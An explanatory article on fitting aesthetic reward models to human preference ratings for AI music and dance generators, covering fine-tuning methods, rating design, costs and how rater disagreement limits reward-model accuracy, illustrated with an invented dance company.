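# Learning aesthetic reward functions from human feedback for AI music and choreography

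## What an aesthetic reward function is and how it is used

An aesthetic reward function takes a piece of music or a dance and returns a single number that estimates how much people will enjoy it. Researchers fit these functions to human judgements, usually by asking people which of two clips is better. They then use the fitted function, called a reward model, to improve a generator, which is a model that produces music or movement, for example by turning a written prompt into a song or a song into a dance. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score.

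Developers first train a generator to imitate a large collection of recordings or motion capture (dancers' movements recorded as data), adjusting it until it gives high probability to similar material. This teaches it what is typical. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024), in *MusicRL*, a Google DeepMind project, observed that learning to predict the next fragment of audio "lacks any prior knowledge about musicality". Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, argue that this kind of training captures surface patterns and misses what moves a listener. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wrote that generators trained to mimic human movement often produce monotonous, simple dances because nothing in the training concerns difficulty or beauty.

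One experiment measured the gap between dances that are typical of the training data and dances that people like. In *EDGE*, Tseng, Castellon and Liu (2022) trained a music-to-dance generator by imitation and recruited 147 people to compare its dances with real ones and with those of older systems. Raising a setting called the guidance weight ties the generator's movement more tightly to the music but reduces variety. At the neutral setting, the variety of the dances closely matched that of real dancing, and raters placed them slightly below the real ones (1,601 against 1,653 on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess). A higher weight reduced variety and lifted the rating to 1,751, so raters preferred dances that matched the data less closely. The result is also a reason not to oversell preference training, since imitation with an adjusted guidance weight had already outscored motion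 capture of real dancers.

Nobody has yet written a formula for the missing quality. A retro guitar solo and a techno-pop beat could both be fair responses to "upbeat workout music", an example prompt from Cideron and colleagues. In dance research, a popular candidate is the beat-alignment score, which measures how closely the moments when the joints slow down match the beats of the music. Tseng and colleagues point out that a good dance in half time or double time will score badly on at least one version of it. In their tests, real dances scored 0.24, below the 0.26 and 0.27 of their own generator, EDGE. Bailando, an older system trained with reinforcement learning to improve this score, reached 0.23 and lost about nine in ten comparisons with EDGE. The two systems differ in many other ways, so training for beat alignment may not be why Bailando lost, but it was not enough to win the raters'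 approval.

### One round of rating and training

Developers therefore ask people, working in rounds. They choose a set of prompts or songs and have the generator make several clips for each. Raters either score each clip or say which of two is better (a pairwise comparison). The developers then fit the reward model so that it tends to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Next, they fine-tune the generator, training it further to raise its score on the reward model. Finally, people compare clips from the old and new generators. This check is necessary because a higher score may come from errors in the reward model. Any further round starts from the fine-tuned generator, whose clips may no longer resemble the ones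 people rated.

Implementations of this outline vary. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator for which separate judgements of musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt were collected, and a reward model was fitted to each. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes training the generator directly on pairs of ranked clips, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each of about 500 prompts, the team wrote four combinations of caption and lyrics and generated four candidates per combination, about 8,000 clips in all. Music experts ranked every group of four, and the team trained on the pair with the widest gap in each group, about 2,000 pairs in total.

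A reward model is also useful without fine-tuning the generator. In best-of-N selection, developers generate N clips and keep the one with the highest score. Each delivered clip takes as much computing as generating N clips.

### Two families of generator

Fine-tuning works differently in the two main families of generator. Token models generate a clip much as a language model generates text. In music, a neural codec (a learned compression program) turns sound into a string of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. The generator computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the string and repeats. The codec then converts the finished string back into sound. MusicLM, the Google model that Cideron and colleagues started from, works this way. Wang and colleagues used the same approach for dance, with tokens that represent fragments of movement. They treated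 every token as a decision and gave one reward at the end of the dance. Because a token model computes the probability of each choice, developers can directly raise the probability of the choices that led to a well-liked clip.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real clips, and the network learns to recover the clean version. To make a new dance, the diffusion model EDGE starts with pure noise, estimates the finished dance, mixes back slightly less noise than before, and repeats until no noise remains. It produces all the frames of a five-second clip together, and builds longer dances by making the start of each clip match the last 2.5 seconds of the previous one. Flow-matching models are closely related, but learn which direction to push a noisy clip at each step so that it becomes a plausible one. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) applies preference fine-tuning to a music generator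 of this type. Developers can't quickly compute the exact probability of a finished clip with either diffusion or flow-matching models, so methods designed for token models need adapting.

Some music systems combine the two approaches. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces both to 2023 in music and describes later hybrids, in which a language model plans a song's coarse structure and a diffusion or flow model renders the sound. It also reports that fine-tuning on preferences after the main training has become more common.

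### How a computer stores a dance

A dance generator works on a table of numbers with one row per frame. Tseng and colleagues used SMPL, a standard digital body with 24 joints. Each row has six numbers for the rotation of each joint, three for the position of the whole body, and four yes-or-no values for whether the heel and toe of each foot touch the floor, which makes 24 × 6 + 3 + 4 = 151 numbers. A five-second clip at 30 frames a second therefore has 22,650. *ChoreoMuse* (2025) also uses six numbers per rotation when it generates movement, because three are enough to specify a rotation but can jump abruptly while the joint turns smoothly. *DanceEditor* (2025) uses the same arrangement of joints, position and foot contacts.

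Storing rotations instead of joint positions keeps each bone's length fixed. Bailando works with positions, and Tseng and colleagues found that its dancers' bones grew or shrank by up to 20% during a dance.

Software draws the table for raters as a moving skeleton or as a body with a surface (a mesh), and *ChoreoMuse* then generates video of a dancer from it. The 151 numbers don't describe the dancer's face, fingers or costume, so raters who watch a finished video may respond to things that a reward model given only the joint rotations cannot detect.

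### Measuring how far a generator has moved

A reward model is trained only on the kinds of clip that people rated, so its scores are less reliable for other kinds. Developers therefore usually keep the generator close to its original behavior during fine-tuning, and they measure its drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they sample many clips from the fine-tuned generator, divide each clip's probability under that generator by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two generators behave identically.

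Suppose the original generator makes slow and fast dances equally often. If the fine-tuned generator makes nine fast dances in ten, the divergence is about 0.37, and if it stops making slow dances altogether, the divergence is 0.69. If instead one dance in ten comes in a style that the original would have produced once in a million tries, the divergence is about 1.06. The measure therefore penalizes novelty heavily and lost variety rather lightly, which matters to anyone who wants a generator to keep its range. Developers subtract some multiple of the divergence from the reward, and this KL penalty determines how far the generator can move from the original before the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

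A distributional distance compares a set of generated clips with a reference set, usually of real recordings or dances. It doesn't require access to the generator's probabilities. The common version, the Fréchet distance, represents each clip as a list of features and compares the averages and spreads of those features in the two sets. A small distance means that the generated clips resemble the reference clips as a group.

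The evidence is against treating a small distance as a sign of quality. In music, the Fréchet Audio Distance changes with the choice of features and reference set, and Modrzejewski and colleagues describe its correlation with human preference as weak. The dance results are worse. When Tseng and colleagues measured real dances from their test set against the training set, they got 41.4. The output of FACT, the generator that raters liked least, got 12.75, which would make it far better than real dancing. On another version of the distance, their own generator's score worsened during the second half of training, while raters found its dances better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the tiny test set and crude movement features are to blame, and think that richer features could make the distance useful. *AHEADance* (2026), on a humanoid robot that dances to streaming music, still reports a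 Fréchet distance from real dance, along with tests of how well the movement fits the song.

### From composition rules to listeners' choices

Early rewards for music came from textbook rules of composition. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a melody generator trained on 30,000 songs. Its output was dull, with 63% of notes belonging to excessively repeated runs. They wrote a reward for melodies that stay in key, start on the home note, resolve their leaps, repeat their motifs, have a single highest and a single lowest note, and don't repeat one pitch too much. They then fine-tuned the generator on this reward, with a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned from real songs.

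The generator followed the rules roughly in proportion to how many points they carried. Each excessive repetition lost it 100 points, and repeated notes almost disappeared in all three variants tested. A unique highest or lowest note added only 3 points, and melodies with a single highest note became rarer in all three. Notes outside the key also became more common, rising from 0.1% to 1% or less in two variants and to 29% in the third. Yet in a study with 192 ratings, listeners clearly preferred every variant's melodies to those of the original generator. The rules therefore helped with single-line melodies that started from a low level. Jaques and colleagues called the rules "an incomplete measure of task success", and Cideron and colleagues later listed obstacles to going further: rules can contradict each other, somebody has to balance them, and music theory only approximates taste.

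The alternative came from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues studied tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot specify. They showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the program on that model while more answers came in. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, made in under an hour. People had already steered computer-made pictures by picking favourites, a method called interactive evolution. The reward model reduced the amount people had to judge to less than 1% of what the program did, because it scored the attempts that nobody had time to watch.

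Music followed in February 2024, when Cideron and colleagues let the public use MusicLM and collected 300,000 choices between pairs of clips. They fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to fine-tune the generator. They describe the result, *MusicRL*, as the first music generator fine-tuned from human feedback, and raters preferred its clips to the original's. Two months earlier, Wang and colleagues had trained a reward model for dance without raters. They disturbed a generator with increasing amounts of random noise and assumed that the noisier dances were worse. A reward model can learn from such data to tell a clean dance from a broken one, but it is much less clear whether it learns anything about which of two clean dances an audience would enjoy more.

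### An invented dance company

An invented dance company serves as an example. It has a pretrained music-to-dance generator and wants dances that its audiences will like. It also has 24 raters and a budget of 1,200 clip pairs, each judged by three people, which makes 3,600 judgements, or 150 per rater. If a rater watches two ten-second clips and takes another ten seconds to choose, all 150 judgements take 75 minutes, which fits into an afternoon with breaks.

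The budget of 1,200 pairs is small by the standards of published work, but not unreasonably so. Cideron and colleagues had 250 times as many pairs, but StepAudio 3 Music used only about 2,000. *DRAGON* (2025) reports that a reward model fitted to 2,301 ratings of 1,676 pieces by 63 raters improved the generated music, as judged by people. The company could have bought single judgements of 3,600 pairs. Buying three judgements per pair gives it fewer distinct dances but shows where its raters disagree. The company also cannot train on any pairs that it sets aside to test the reward model or to compare the fine-tuned generator with the original.

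## Collecting ratings of music and dance

Before collecting ratings, the dance company has to decide what to ask, how raters should answer, who the raters should be and which dances they should see. These decisions limit what the reward model can learn, and later steps can't recover information the raters were never asked to give.

### What to ask

The simplest way to collect ratings is to ask people which of two clips is better. People then decide what "better" means, and their reasons can conflict. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers to compare pairs of music clips separately on fidelity (sound quality) and musicality. The two answers matched in only 61% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, a single vote would have combined the two judgments without showing how much each counted.

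Cideron and colleagues collected ratings of sound quality and of general preference from different people. Three raters scored each 20-second clip from 1 to 5 on sound quality alone. Members of the public chose the clip they preferred, with no instructions, so as not to push them towards particular qualities. Their choices had little to do with sound quality or the prompt. The clip with the higher predicted sound quality won 53.3% of the time, and the clip that an automatic measure placed closer to the prompt won 51.6%, where chance would give 50%. Both measures make mistakes, which would hide part of any real effect, but the votes seem to have depended mostly on other qualities.

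Instructions can also lead annotators to judge defects rather than enjoyment. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes MotionPercept, a large set of judgements of computer-generated movement. Its annotators looked for the motion that was "most natural, visually pleasing, and free of artifacts", and a guide showed them examples of what to reject, such as stuttering, impossible postures and hands embedded in a leg. A reward model fitted to their answers mostly detects faults, so the dance company could use it to filter out dances with such faults. The annotators judged everyday actions and exercises, such as drinking, walking and skipping rope, so their answers contain nothing about choreography.

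Some developers use automatic scorers instead of collecting human ratings. *MR-FlowDPO* treats human preference data as too difficult to scale and builds 90,000 training pairs from automatic scorers of text match, production quality and musical consistency. The production-quality scorer was trained on human annotations, so this approach partly reuses ratings that somebody else collected for another purpose.

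### Scores, pairs and choices among four

When raters score each clip from 1 to 5, developers can average the scores and compare them across the whole collection. But raters use the scale differently, so one person may give a 4 to a clip that another gives a 3. A single rater's standard can also shift. After ten poor clips, someone may give a 4 to a clip they would have given a 3 at the start. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reward model for music, cites older rating studies on both kinds of drift and argues that the problem is especially bad for music because preferences depend so much on individual taste.

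Differences in raters' generosity can put clips in the wrong order, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a score is the sum of a clip's appeal and the rater's generosity, generosity has a standard deviation of half a point across raters, and a different group of four people scores each clip. This variation alone gives the gap between two clips' averages a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If one clip is really better by a quarter of a point, it will still get the lower average about one time in four. Generosity cancels out when the same person compares both clips. It also cancels out when the same people score every clip, though their scoring can still drift during the session.

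A 100-point scale lets experts record smaller differences than a coarser scale does, but they still have to agree on what a 70 means. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses 1,569 Chinese songs that four experts scored out of 100 for singing, melody, arrangement, audio quality and overall quality.

Comparisons discard the strength of a preference, because a rater who finds one dance slightly better gives the same answer as one who finds it far better. Repeated votes recover some of this information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a clip that wins six votes in ten scores 0.4 points above its rival, and one that wins nine in ten scores 2.2 points above. But a vote share measures how reliably people prefer a clip, not how strongly, so a dance that everyone finds very slightly better wins every vote. With three votes on each pair,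 the company can also see only two possible splits, 3–0 or 2–1.

A comparison also can't show whether either clip is good. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) therefore let visitors to *Music Arena*, a public website for comparing generated music, answer A, B, tie, or both bad. Huang and colleagues allowed ties so that workers wouldn't have to choose at random, and workers chose ties in 25% of fidelity judgements and 19% of musicality judgements. Developers often discard these answers. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties from their analysis, while Kim, Lee and colleagues counted Music Arena's ties as half a win for each clip but removed the "both bad" votes. Removing those votes wastes direct evidence of poor quality that could help a reward model recognise bad work.

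MotionPercept's annotators picked the best of four movements instead of choosing between two. Each choice gives three comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others, and 18,260 questions produced 52,563 usable pairs. The choice doesn't show how the other three compare with each other. Raters have to rank all four to provide that, as music experts did for StepAudio 3, and each full ranking gives six comparisons. The three pairs from a single choice are also less informative than three separate judgements, since one careless click can make all three wrong.

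The team adapted the question to each of its two generators. Annotators picked the best of four movements from MDM, whose output was varied but unstable, and the worst of four from FLAME, whose output was steadier but less varied. Four-way questions suit movement better than music because all four videos can play at once, which took about three seconds here. Four 20-second songs take 80 seconds to hear one after another, and by the fourth the rater has to remember the first.

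### A public trophy and a trained panel

Cideron and colleagues collected their 300,000 comparisons through the public web page for MusicLM. A visitor typed a prompt or picked a suggested one, and the page returned two 20-second clips. The visitor could then award a trophy to their favourite or skip the choice. The team counted only the choices of people who had played both clips.

The main argument for this design is that the raters are the people who use the generator, listening to music they asked for. Cideron and colleagues point out that paid raters often live in different countries from the users and have different musical backgrounds. Because they work for pay, they also need detailed instructions, which introduce biases. Votes on a public page also cost little, so the team could collect far more than the roughly 100,000 comparisons that paid projects rarely exceed.

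With this method, the developers cannot tell why a visitor awarded no trophy. The visitor may have liked both clips, disliked both or closed the page. Visitors who did award one may have had the clearest preferences, which would make the rated pairs easier than average, or may just have been the most enthusiastic users. Playing both clips is also weak evidence that a visitor listened to them. Music Arena gathers a little more evidence by unlocking the vote only after four seconds of each track and logging when the visitor presses play and pause. It also offers a download of the winning track, which gives visitors a reason to choose the one they would keep, but also a reason to avoid a tie.

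The MotionPercept team recruited ten annotators, gave them a written guide with video examples, and required them to pass a pilot test before starting. An expert then inspected a random 10% of each batch. If the annotators' answers matched the expert's in more than 90% of the sample, the batch was accepted; otherwise the annotators redid the whole batch. The team also revised the guide when inspections turned up problems. Annotators chose "all good" or "all bad" in only 2.29% of questions, so they could nearly always state a preference.

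These rules are good at catching carelessness, and they suit questions with a right answer, such as whether a hand has gone through a leg, but they would be a poor way to collect ratings of taste. A rater who enjoys strange, angular dances would fail a 90% test against an expert who doesn't, and would have to redo the work until the disagreement disappeared. This kind of training may explain some of the consistency in MotionPercept's data, which matters when comparing its agreement figures with those for music.

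The company can catch inattentive raters without judging their taste by including a question with an obvious answer. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) gave each participant one extra question comparing a professional recording with white noise. The equivalent for dance is a pair in which one figure has obviously collapsed. With these checks in place, expert inspection makes sense only for questions about faults.

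### Ratings that others have published

Music developers can start from existing ratings in four commonly used open datasets. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained TuneJury on all four together. The datasets differ in who the raters were and what they were asked to judge.

| Set | Raters | Question | Answers | Generators | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Arena | Website visitors | Which of two clips made from your own prompt is better? | A, B, tie, both bad | 14 in the data to January 2026 | 6,080 clips in one 2026 study |
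| AIME | More than 2,500 paid online participants | Which clip do you prefer? Which fits these tags better? | A or B | 12, plus human recordings | 15,600 comparisons |
| MusicPrefs | Paid online workers | Which has better fidelity? Which has better musicality? | A, B, tie | 7 | 2,520 pairs |
| SongEval | 16 trained musicians, four per song | How good is the song in five respects? | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2,399 songs |

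Grötschla and colleagues collected the AIME dataset using 100 combinations of tags. For each combination, they had one clip from each of 12 generators and one human recording, which makes 78 possible pairs. They asked which clip in each pair participants preferred and which better matched the tags. Each participant answered three questions of each kind, and each question got about one answer, so the dataset can be used to rank generators but can't show where listeners disagree about a particular pair. The participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. They heard ten seconds of instrumental music. For longer tracks, the team chose the most energetic ten seconds to avoid silence, so a generator that produces a good climax but a poor introduction would still do well.

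Half of AIME's answers are not about liking. Kim, Lee and colleagues nevertheless used all 15,600 answers to learn a single preference score, and AIME supplied most of their training data. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026), which uses AIME for evaluation, keeps only the preference half. Keeping only that half is safer when the reward is meant to capture enjoyment.

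Huang and colleagues generated 183,000 clips for MusicPrefs, the figure listed in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025), but workers compared only 2,520 pairs, 120 for each pairing of generators. The workers never saw the prompts, because Huang and colleagues wanted them to judge the sound alone. A reward model trained on these comparisons can learn what sounds good but not what suits a request, even if it takes both prompt and clip as input.

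SongEval is the only one of the four with whole songs, which average three and a half minutes. In *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked musicians to score coherence, memorability, clarity of structure, overall musicality and the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing. They state that the scores approximate an expert consensus rather than personal taste. Whole songs take a long time to rate. Listening to 140 hours of music four times takes about 560 hours, or 35 for each musician, whereas all 7,800 of AIME's preference questions required about 43 hours of listening.

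To use SongEval alongside the comparisons, Kim, Lee and colleagues paired songs whose average scores differed by at least half a point. This margin is sensible because different musicians may have scored the two songs, and the gap may partly reflect that some score more generously than others. It also excludes close pairs, which are the hardest for a reward model to rank.

Fixed sets of ratings also become outdated as new generators appear. SongEval covers songs from Suno, Udio, Mureka, DiffRhythm and YuE. When *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used it to train automatic judges, the organisers had to collect new expert ratings of songs from six other generators to test whether the judges worked on them. Music Arena keeps collecting ratings and plans to release them monthly. Its visitors choose their own prompts, which makes the ratings more realistic,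 but Kim, Chi and colleagues expect these visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI.

### Which clips to show

The three comparison sets are of limited use for fine-tuning because they compare clips from different generators. Generators differ in timbre and mixing, so a reward model can do well on such pairs by learning to recognise the better generator, which doesn't help during fine-tuning, when both clips come from the same one. The MusicLM trophies and the MotionPercept choices come from comparisons between clips that one generator made from a single prompt. The dance company should likewise compare clips that its own generator made for the same song.

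Even then, the version of the model matters. Cideron and colleagues collected trophies for one version of MusicLM and fine-tuned another, and they say that using on-policy ratings (ratings of clips from the current version) would be a clear improvement. The MotionPercept team left real motion capture out of its questions for a related reason. It expected real movement to be so much better that a reward model could tell it from generated movement too easily and would learn little about the differences among generated movements.

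### How to show a dance

Raters can listen to generated music directly, but generated dance is a table of joint rotations that developers must first turn into a moving figure. A stick figure is quick to draw and keeps attention on the movement, but it has no volume, so a hand passing through a thigh looks like two lines crossing. A mesh body shows the hand sinking into the leg. Raters may like or dislike the body itself, though, so every dance in the study should use the same one.

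The camera can also hide faults. MotionPercept's guide warns against figures that drift when they should be stepping. If the camera travels with the dancer over a plain floor, drifting looks much like dancing on the spot. A fixed camera and a patterned floor make the drifting visible, and a front view is closest to what a seated audience will see.

MotionPercept's annotators judged movement without music. Raters who watch a dance in silence can judge balance and smoothness, but they can't tell whether a jump lands on the beat. Since the company's dances accompany songs, the company should play the music for raters. Both dances in a pair should use the same passage so that a good song helps both equally. Asking separate questions about dances shown in silence would be useful only if the company wanted a reward for movement quality alone.

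Clip length limits what raters can notice. A MotionPercept clip lasts 2.5 seconds (60 frames at 24 frames a second). At 120 beats a minute, that is five beats, long enough to notice a twitch but barely more than one bar of a dance. Ten seconds gives 20 beats, enough for a phrase and its repetition. Some evidence from music suggests that very short clips lose information about taste. When Cideron and colleagues gave their reward model only three to five seconds of each clip, it correctly predicted the public's choices 56% of the time, down from 60% with the full clip.

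It isn't known how often the rendering changes which dance wins, but the company could test this with 600 extra judgements. It could show 100 of its pairs as stick figures to three new raters each. Three more raters per pair would watch the original meshes, because some winners change whenever new people vote. If the stick figures reverse many more results than the new mesh ratings do, the rendering affects which dance wins.

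### What the ratings cost

The earlier estimate of 75 minutes per rater allowed ten seconds for each choice. If raters need only five, each judgement takes 25 seconds, and all 3,600 take 25 hours, or about 63 minutes for each of the 24 raters. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that costs $500. Fifteen minutes of instructions and practice for each rater adds six hours and $120, and the rendering test would add about four hours and $83.

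Real raters may be slower. Kim, Chi and colleagues publish the log of one sample vote on Music Arena, in which the listener played the first track, then the second, then the first again, and voted 82 seconds after starting. At that pace, the company would need 82 hours of rating in total, or nearly three and a half hours per rater, which is too long for one sitting. It should time a few raters before booking all 24, and decide whether to allow replays.

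Playing both dances side by side to one soundtrack could also save time, which is impossible with two pieces of music. Each judgement would then take 15 seconds and the whole job 15 hours. However, raters can't watch two dancers closely at once and may respond to whichever makes the bigger movements. For a first round, showing the dances one after the other in random order is worth the extra ten hours.

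The budget also has to cover ties. If raters declare them as often as Huang and colleagues' workers did for musicality, about 680 of the 3,600 judgements will be ties. The company should still let raters choose "tie" or "both bad", because forced guesses would cost just as much and would look like real preferences.

Comparing complete three-minute dances would take the company's raters 365 hours, about 15 hours each, which is too long. But raters who see only ten seconds of a dance can't judge whether it builds towards its ending or repeats itself for three minutes.

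## Measuring and handling disagreement between raters

When two of the dance company's raters choose different clips, one may have answered carelessly, or they may like different kinds of dancing. Collecting more votes averages out careless answers but doesn't resolve differences in taste. The company therefore needs to know how often its raters disagree and why.

### How often people agree

MotionPercept has the highest agreement. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* gave all ten annotators the same 312 questions, each with six possible answers, to answer independently. All ten gave the same answer to 82.37% of the questions, and two annotators agreed about 90% of the time on average. A few hard questions produced nearly all the disagreement. These figures imply that two annotators agreed only a little over 40% of the time on questions where the ten were not unanimous.

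People agree much less about music than about text summaries. Cideron and colleagues had their own team judge 156 pairs of clips in which a MusicLM user had given a trophy to the one they preferred. The team picked the same clip as the user in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The paper cites agreement of 73–77% on which of two text summaries is better. With only 156 pairs, sampling error alone means the true figure for music could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%.

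Kim, Lee and colleagues ran a smaller check for TuneJury. Two of them listened to 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing how the visitors had voted. One matched the vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they matched each other on 26. If every answer was A or B, both must have agreed with the visitor on 18 pairs and disagreed on 8. Kim, Lee and colleagues warn that 30 pairs are too few for a precise figure. Still, the three agreement counts should be about equal if the two researchers and the visitors had the same tastes and took the same care. The two researchers may both have trained ears, the visitors may have judged the clips against what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, or some visitors may have clicked carelessly.

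### Spotting a fault and having a taste

MotionPercept's annotators looked for faults, which any careful viewer can see, whereas the MusicLM visitors chose what they liked. The agreement rates of 90% and 60% therefore don't show that people agree more about movement than about music.

Raters also agree little about how much they enjoy a dance. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) showed two groups of 25 people half-minute clips of ballet and modern dance and asked how intense their aesthetic experience was. The clips showed real performances, so they had no obvious faults, such as collapsing figures, for raters to agree on. On average, a person's ratings correlated with the mean of the rest of the group at 0.31 to 0.43, depending on the group and the viewing. A few people's ratings correlated negatively with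 the group's. Viewers also rated their enjoyment moment by moment, and at some points one person's enjoyment rose while another's fell.

Agreement also depends on how different the clips are. *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences* reports low agreement about singers and suggests that this may be partly because the recordings were similar. The dance company compares two dances that the same generator made for the same song, so it should expect less agreement than a study that compares good generators with bad ones. Agreement may even fall as the generator improves, because once fine-tuning has removed the obvious faults, the remaining differences will mostly be matters of taste.

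### The best a reward model can do

Low agreement between raters limits how often a reward model can predict a rater's choice. Suppose a share q of the audience prefers clip A to clip B. Two people picked at random both prefer A with probability q² and both prefer B with probability (1−q)², so they agree with probability q² + (1−q)². A reward model with one score per clip predicts the same choice for everyone. At best, it predicts the majority's choice, which matches a random person's with probability max(q, 1−q).

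If every pair splits the audience in the same proportion, with a share q preferring the more popular option, 60% agreement between raters means that q² + (1−q)² = 0.6, so q is about 0.72. A perfect reward model would then be right 72% of the time. Agreement would also be 60% if everybody agreed on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect reward model would then be right on that fifth and on half of the remainder, or 60% of the time.

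No other mixture of pairs falls outside this range. Let d be the gap between the two shares, |2q − 1|. Agreement on a pair is (1 + d²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Agreement of 60% means that d² averages 0.2. Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so d averages at least 0.2. Since the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, d averages at most √0.2, or about 0.45. Putting these two averages into (1 + d)/2 gives accuracies of 60% and 72%.

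The reward model that Cideron and colleagues trained on the trophies, which is 60% accurate, may therefore be at the ceiling or up to 12 points below it. Accounting for sampling error in the 156 pairs widens the range for the ceiling to 52–80%. The calculation also assumes that both judges come from the same audience, but here one was a researcher and the other a visitor. If researchers and visitors like different music, two visitors may agree more than 60% of the time, and the ceiling would be higher.

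The company's three votes per pair cannot narrow the range, because the share of 3–0 results also depends only on the average of d². Collecting ten votes per pair would help. If every pair splits 72 to 28, about 4% of pairs will produce a 10–0 result, compared with about 20% if raters are unanimous on a fifth of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Having ten raters judge 60 pairs would use 600 judgements, a sixth of the budget, and the company would expect about two 10–0 results in the first case and twelve in the second.

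### Telling carelessness from taste

People with identical tastes would also agree only 60% of the time if they answered carelessly enough. The company can check for this by showing raters some pairs a second time.

Suppose each rater has a fixed preference for one clip in every pair but sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident, at the same rate as every other rater. If raters repeat their own answers 80% of the time, about 11% of their answers are accidental errors. Two raters would then agree 80% of the time on pairs where they have the same preference, and 20% of the time where they have opposite preferences. If they agree 60% of the time overall, they truly prefer the same clip in two-thirds of pairs. But if raters repeat their own answers only 60% of the time, accidental errors alone would explain this level of agreement, and there would be no evidence that their tastes differ.

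Repeating 15 of each rater's 150 pairs would add 360 judgements, which would take two and a half hours and cost $50. That is enough to estimate how often raters make the same choice twice, on average, to within about four percentage points, but 15 repeats per person are too few to identify careless raters. The company should leave as long a gap as it can before repeating a pair, and reverse the order of the two clips. Otherwise, a good memory or a habit of choosing the second clip will look like consistency. Even careful raters will be somewhat inconsistent, because people waver between dances they like almost equally.

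Psychologists apply the same reasoning to ratings on a scale. They distinguish shared taste, the part of a person's ratings that others have in common, from private taste, the part that is stable but peculiar to that person. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 suggests that about 60% of the stable variation in dominance ratings was shared and 40% private.

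The beholder index, which Hönekopp proposed for ratings of facial attractiveness, measures this private share directly. It has two versions because a rater's tendency to score high or low overall is hard to interpret. Someone who scores every clip two points lower than everyone else may enjoy the clips less, or may just use the scale differently. One version ignores such overall differences, and the other treats them as taste. The company doesn't have to choose between the versions, because it collects comparisons, which don't record these differences.

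Private taste accounts for much of how people rate both dance and singing. In Isik and Vessel's study, it explained more of the repeatable variation in dance ratings than shared taste did. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 62 listeners rated 330 recordings of 22 trained singers twice, usually about a week apart. Their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.49, so much of the variation in their ratings did not repeat. Private taste accounted for 59–75% of the variation that did. A reward model that gives each clip a single score can't learn private taste.

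Researchers have not settled why people agree more about some things than others. In an earlier study by Vessel's group, ratings correlated with the group average at 0.85 for faces and 0.60 for landscapes, but only 0.31 for artworks. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, suggested that the features of art have no clear relevance to most people's lives, so nothing makes their tastes converge. Bruder and colleagues extended this idea to singing and predicted that listeners would agree most about lullabies, less about pop and least about opera. Listeners did agree more about lullabies than pop (0.51 against 0.40), but agreement about opera was 0.49, almost as high as for lullabies. The company probably can't tell from a dance's style how much its raters will disagree about it.

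Adding raters can make disagreement harder to notice, because the average rating can become very precise and still describe few individuals well. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people's ratings of the beauty of pictures correlated with one another at about 0.40 on average, but the average ratings from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.976.

The company could instead ask raters which dance other people would prefer, to encourage them to set their private tastes aside. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* reports that this instruction had less effect on ratings of abstract art than on ratings of faces. People may know what others find attractive in a face but have little idea what others see in an abstract painting. Raters of unfamiliar choreography may have the same difficulty and have to guess.

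### Dancers and lay audiences

The company can predict some private taste if it knows who is watching. Orgs, Vicary and colleagues (2024), in *Movement synchrony among dance performers predicts brain synchrony among dance spectators*, showed a contemporary work of about half an hour to professional dancers and to novices, who reported their enjoyment as they watched by sliding a finger on a touchscreen. Dancers' enjoyment rose and fell together more than novices' did. The dancers' average also had a correlation of 0.57 with the choreographer's ratings of his own work, while the novices' average had a correlation of −0.35 with them.

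Only 13 dancers and six novices gave usable ratings, and all of them watched the same piece, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Still, the result suggests that a company that uses its own dancers as raters to save money could end up with a generator whose work choreographers like but paying audiences find boring.

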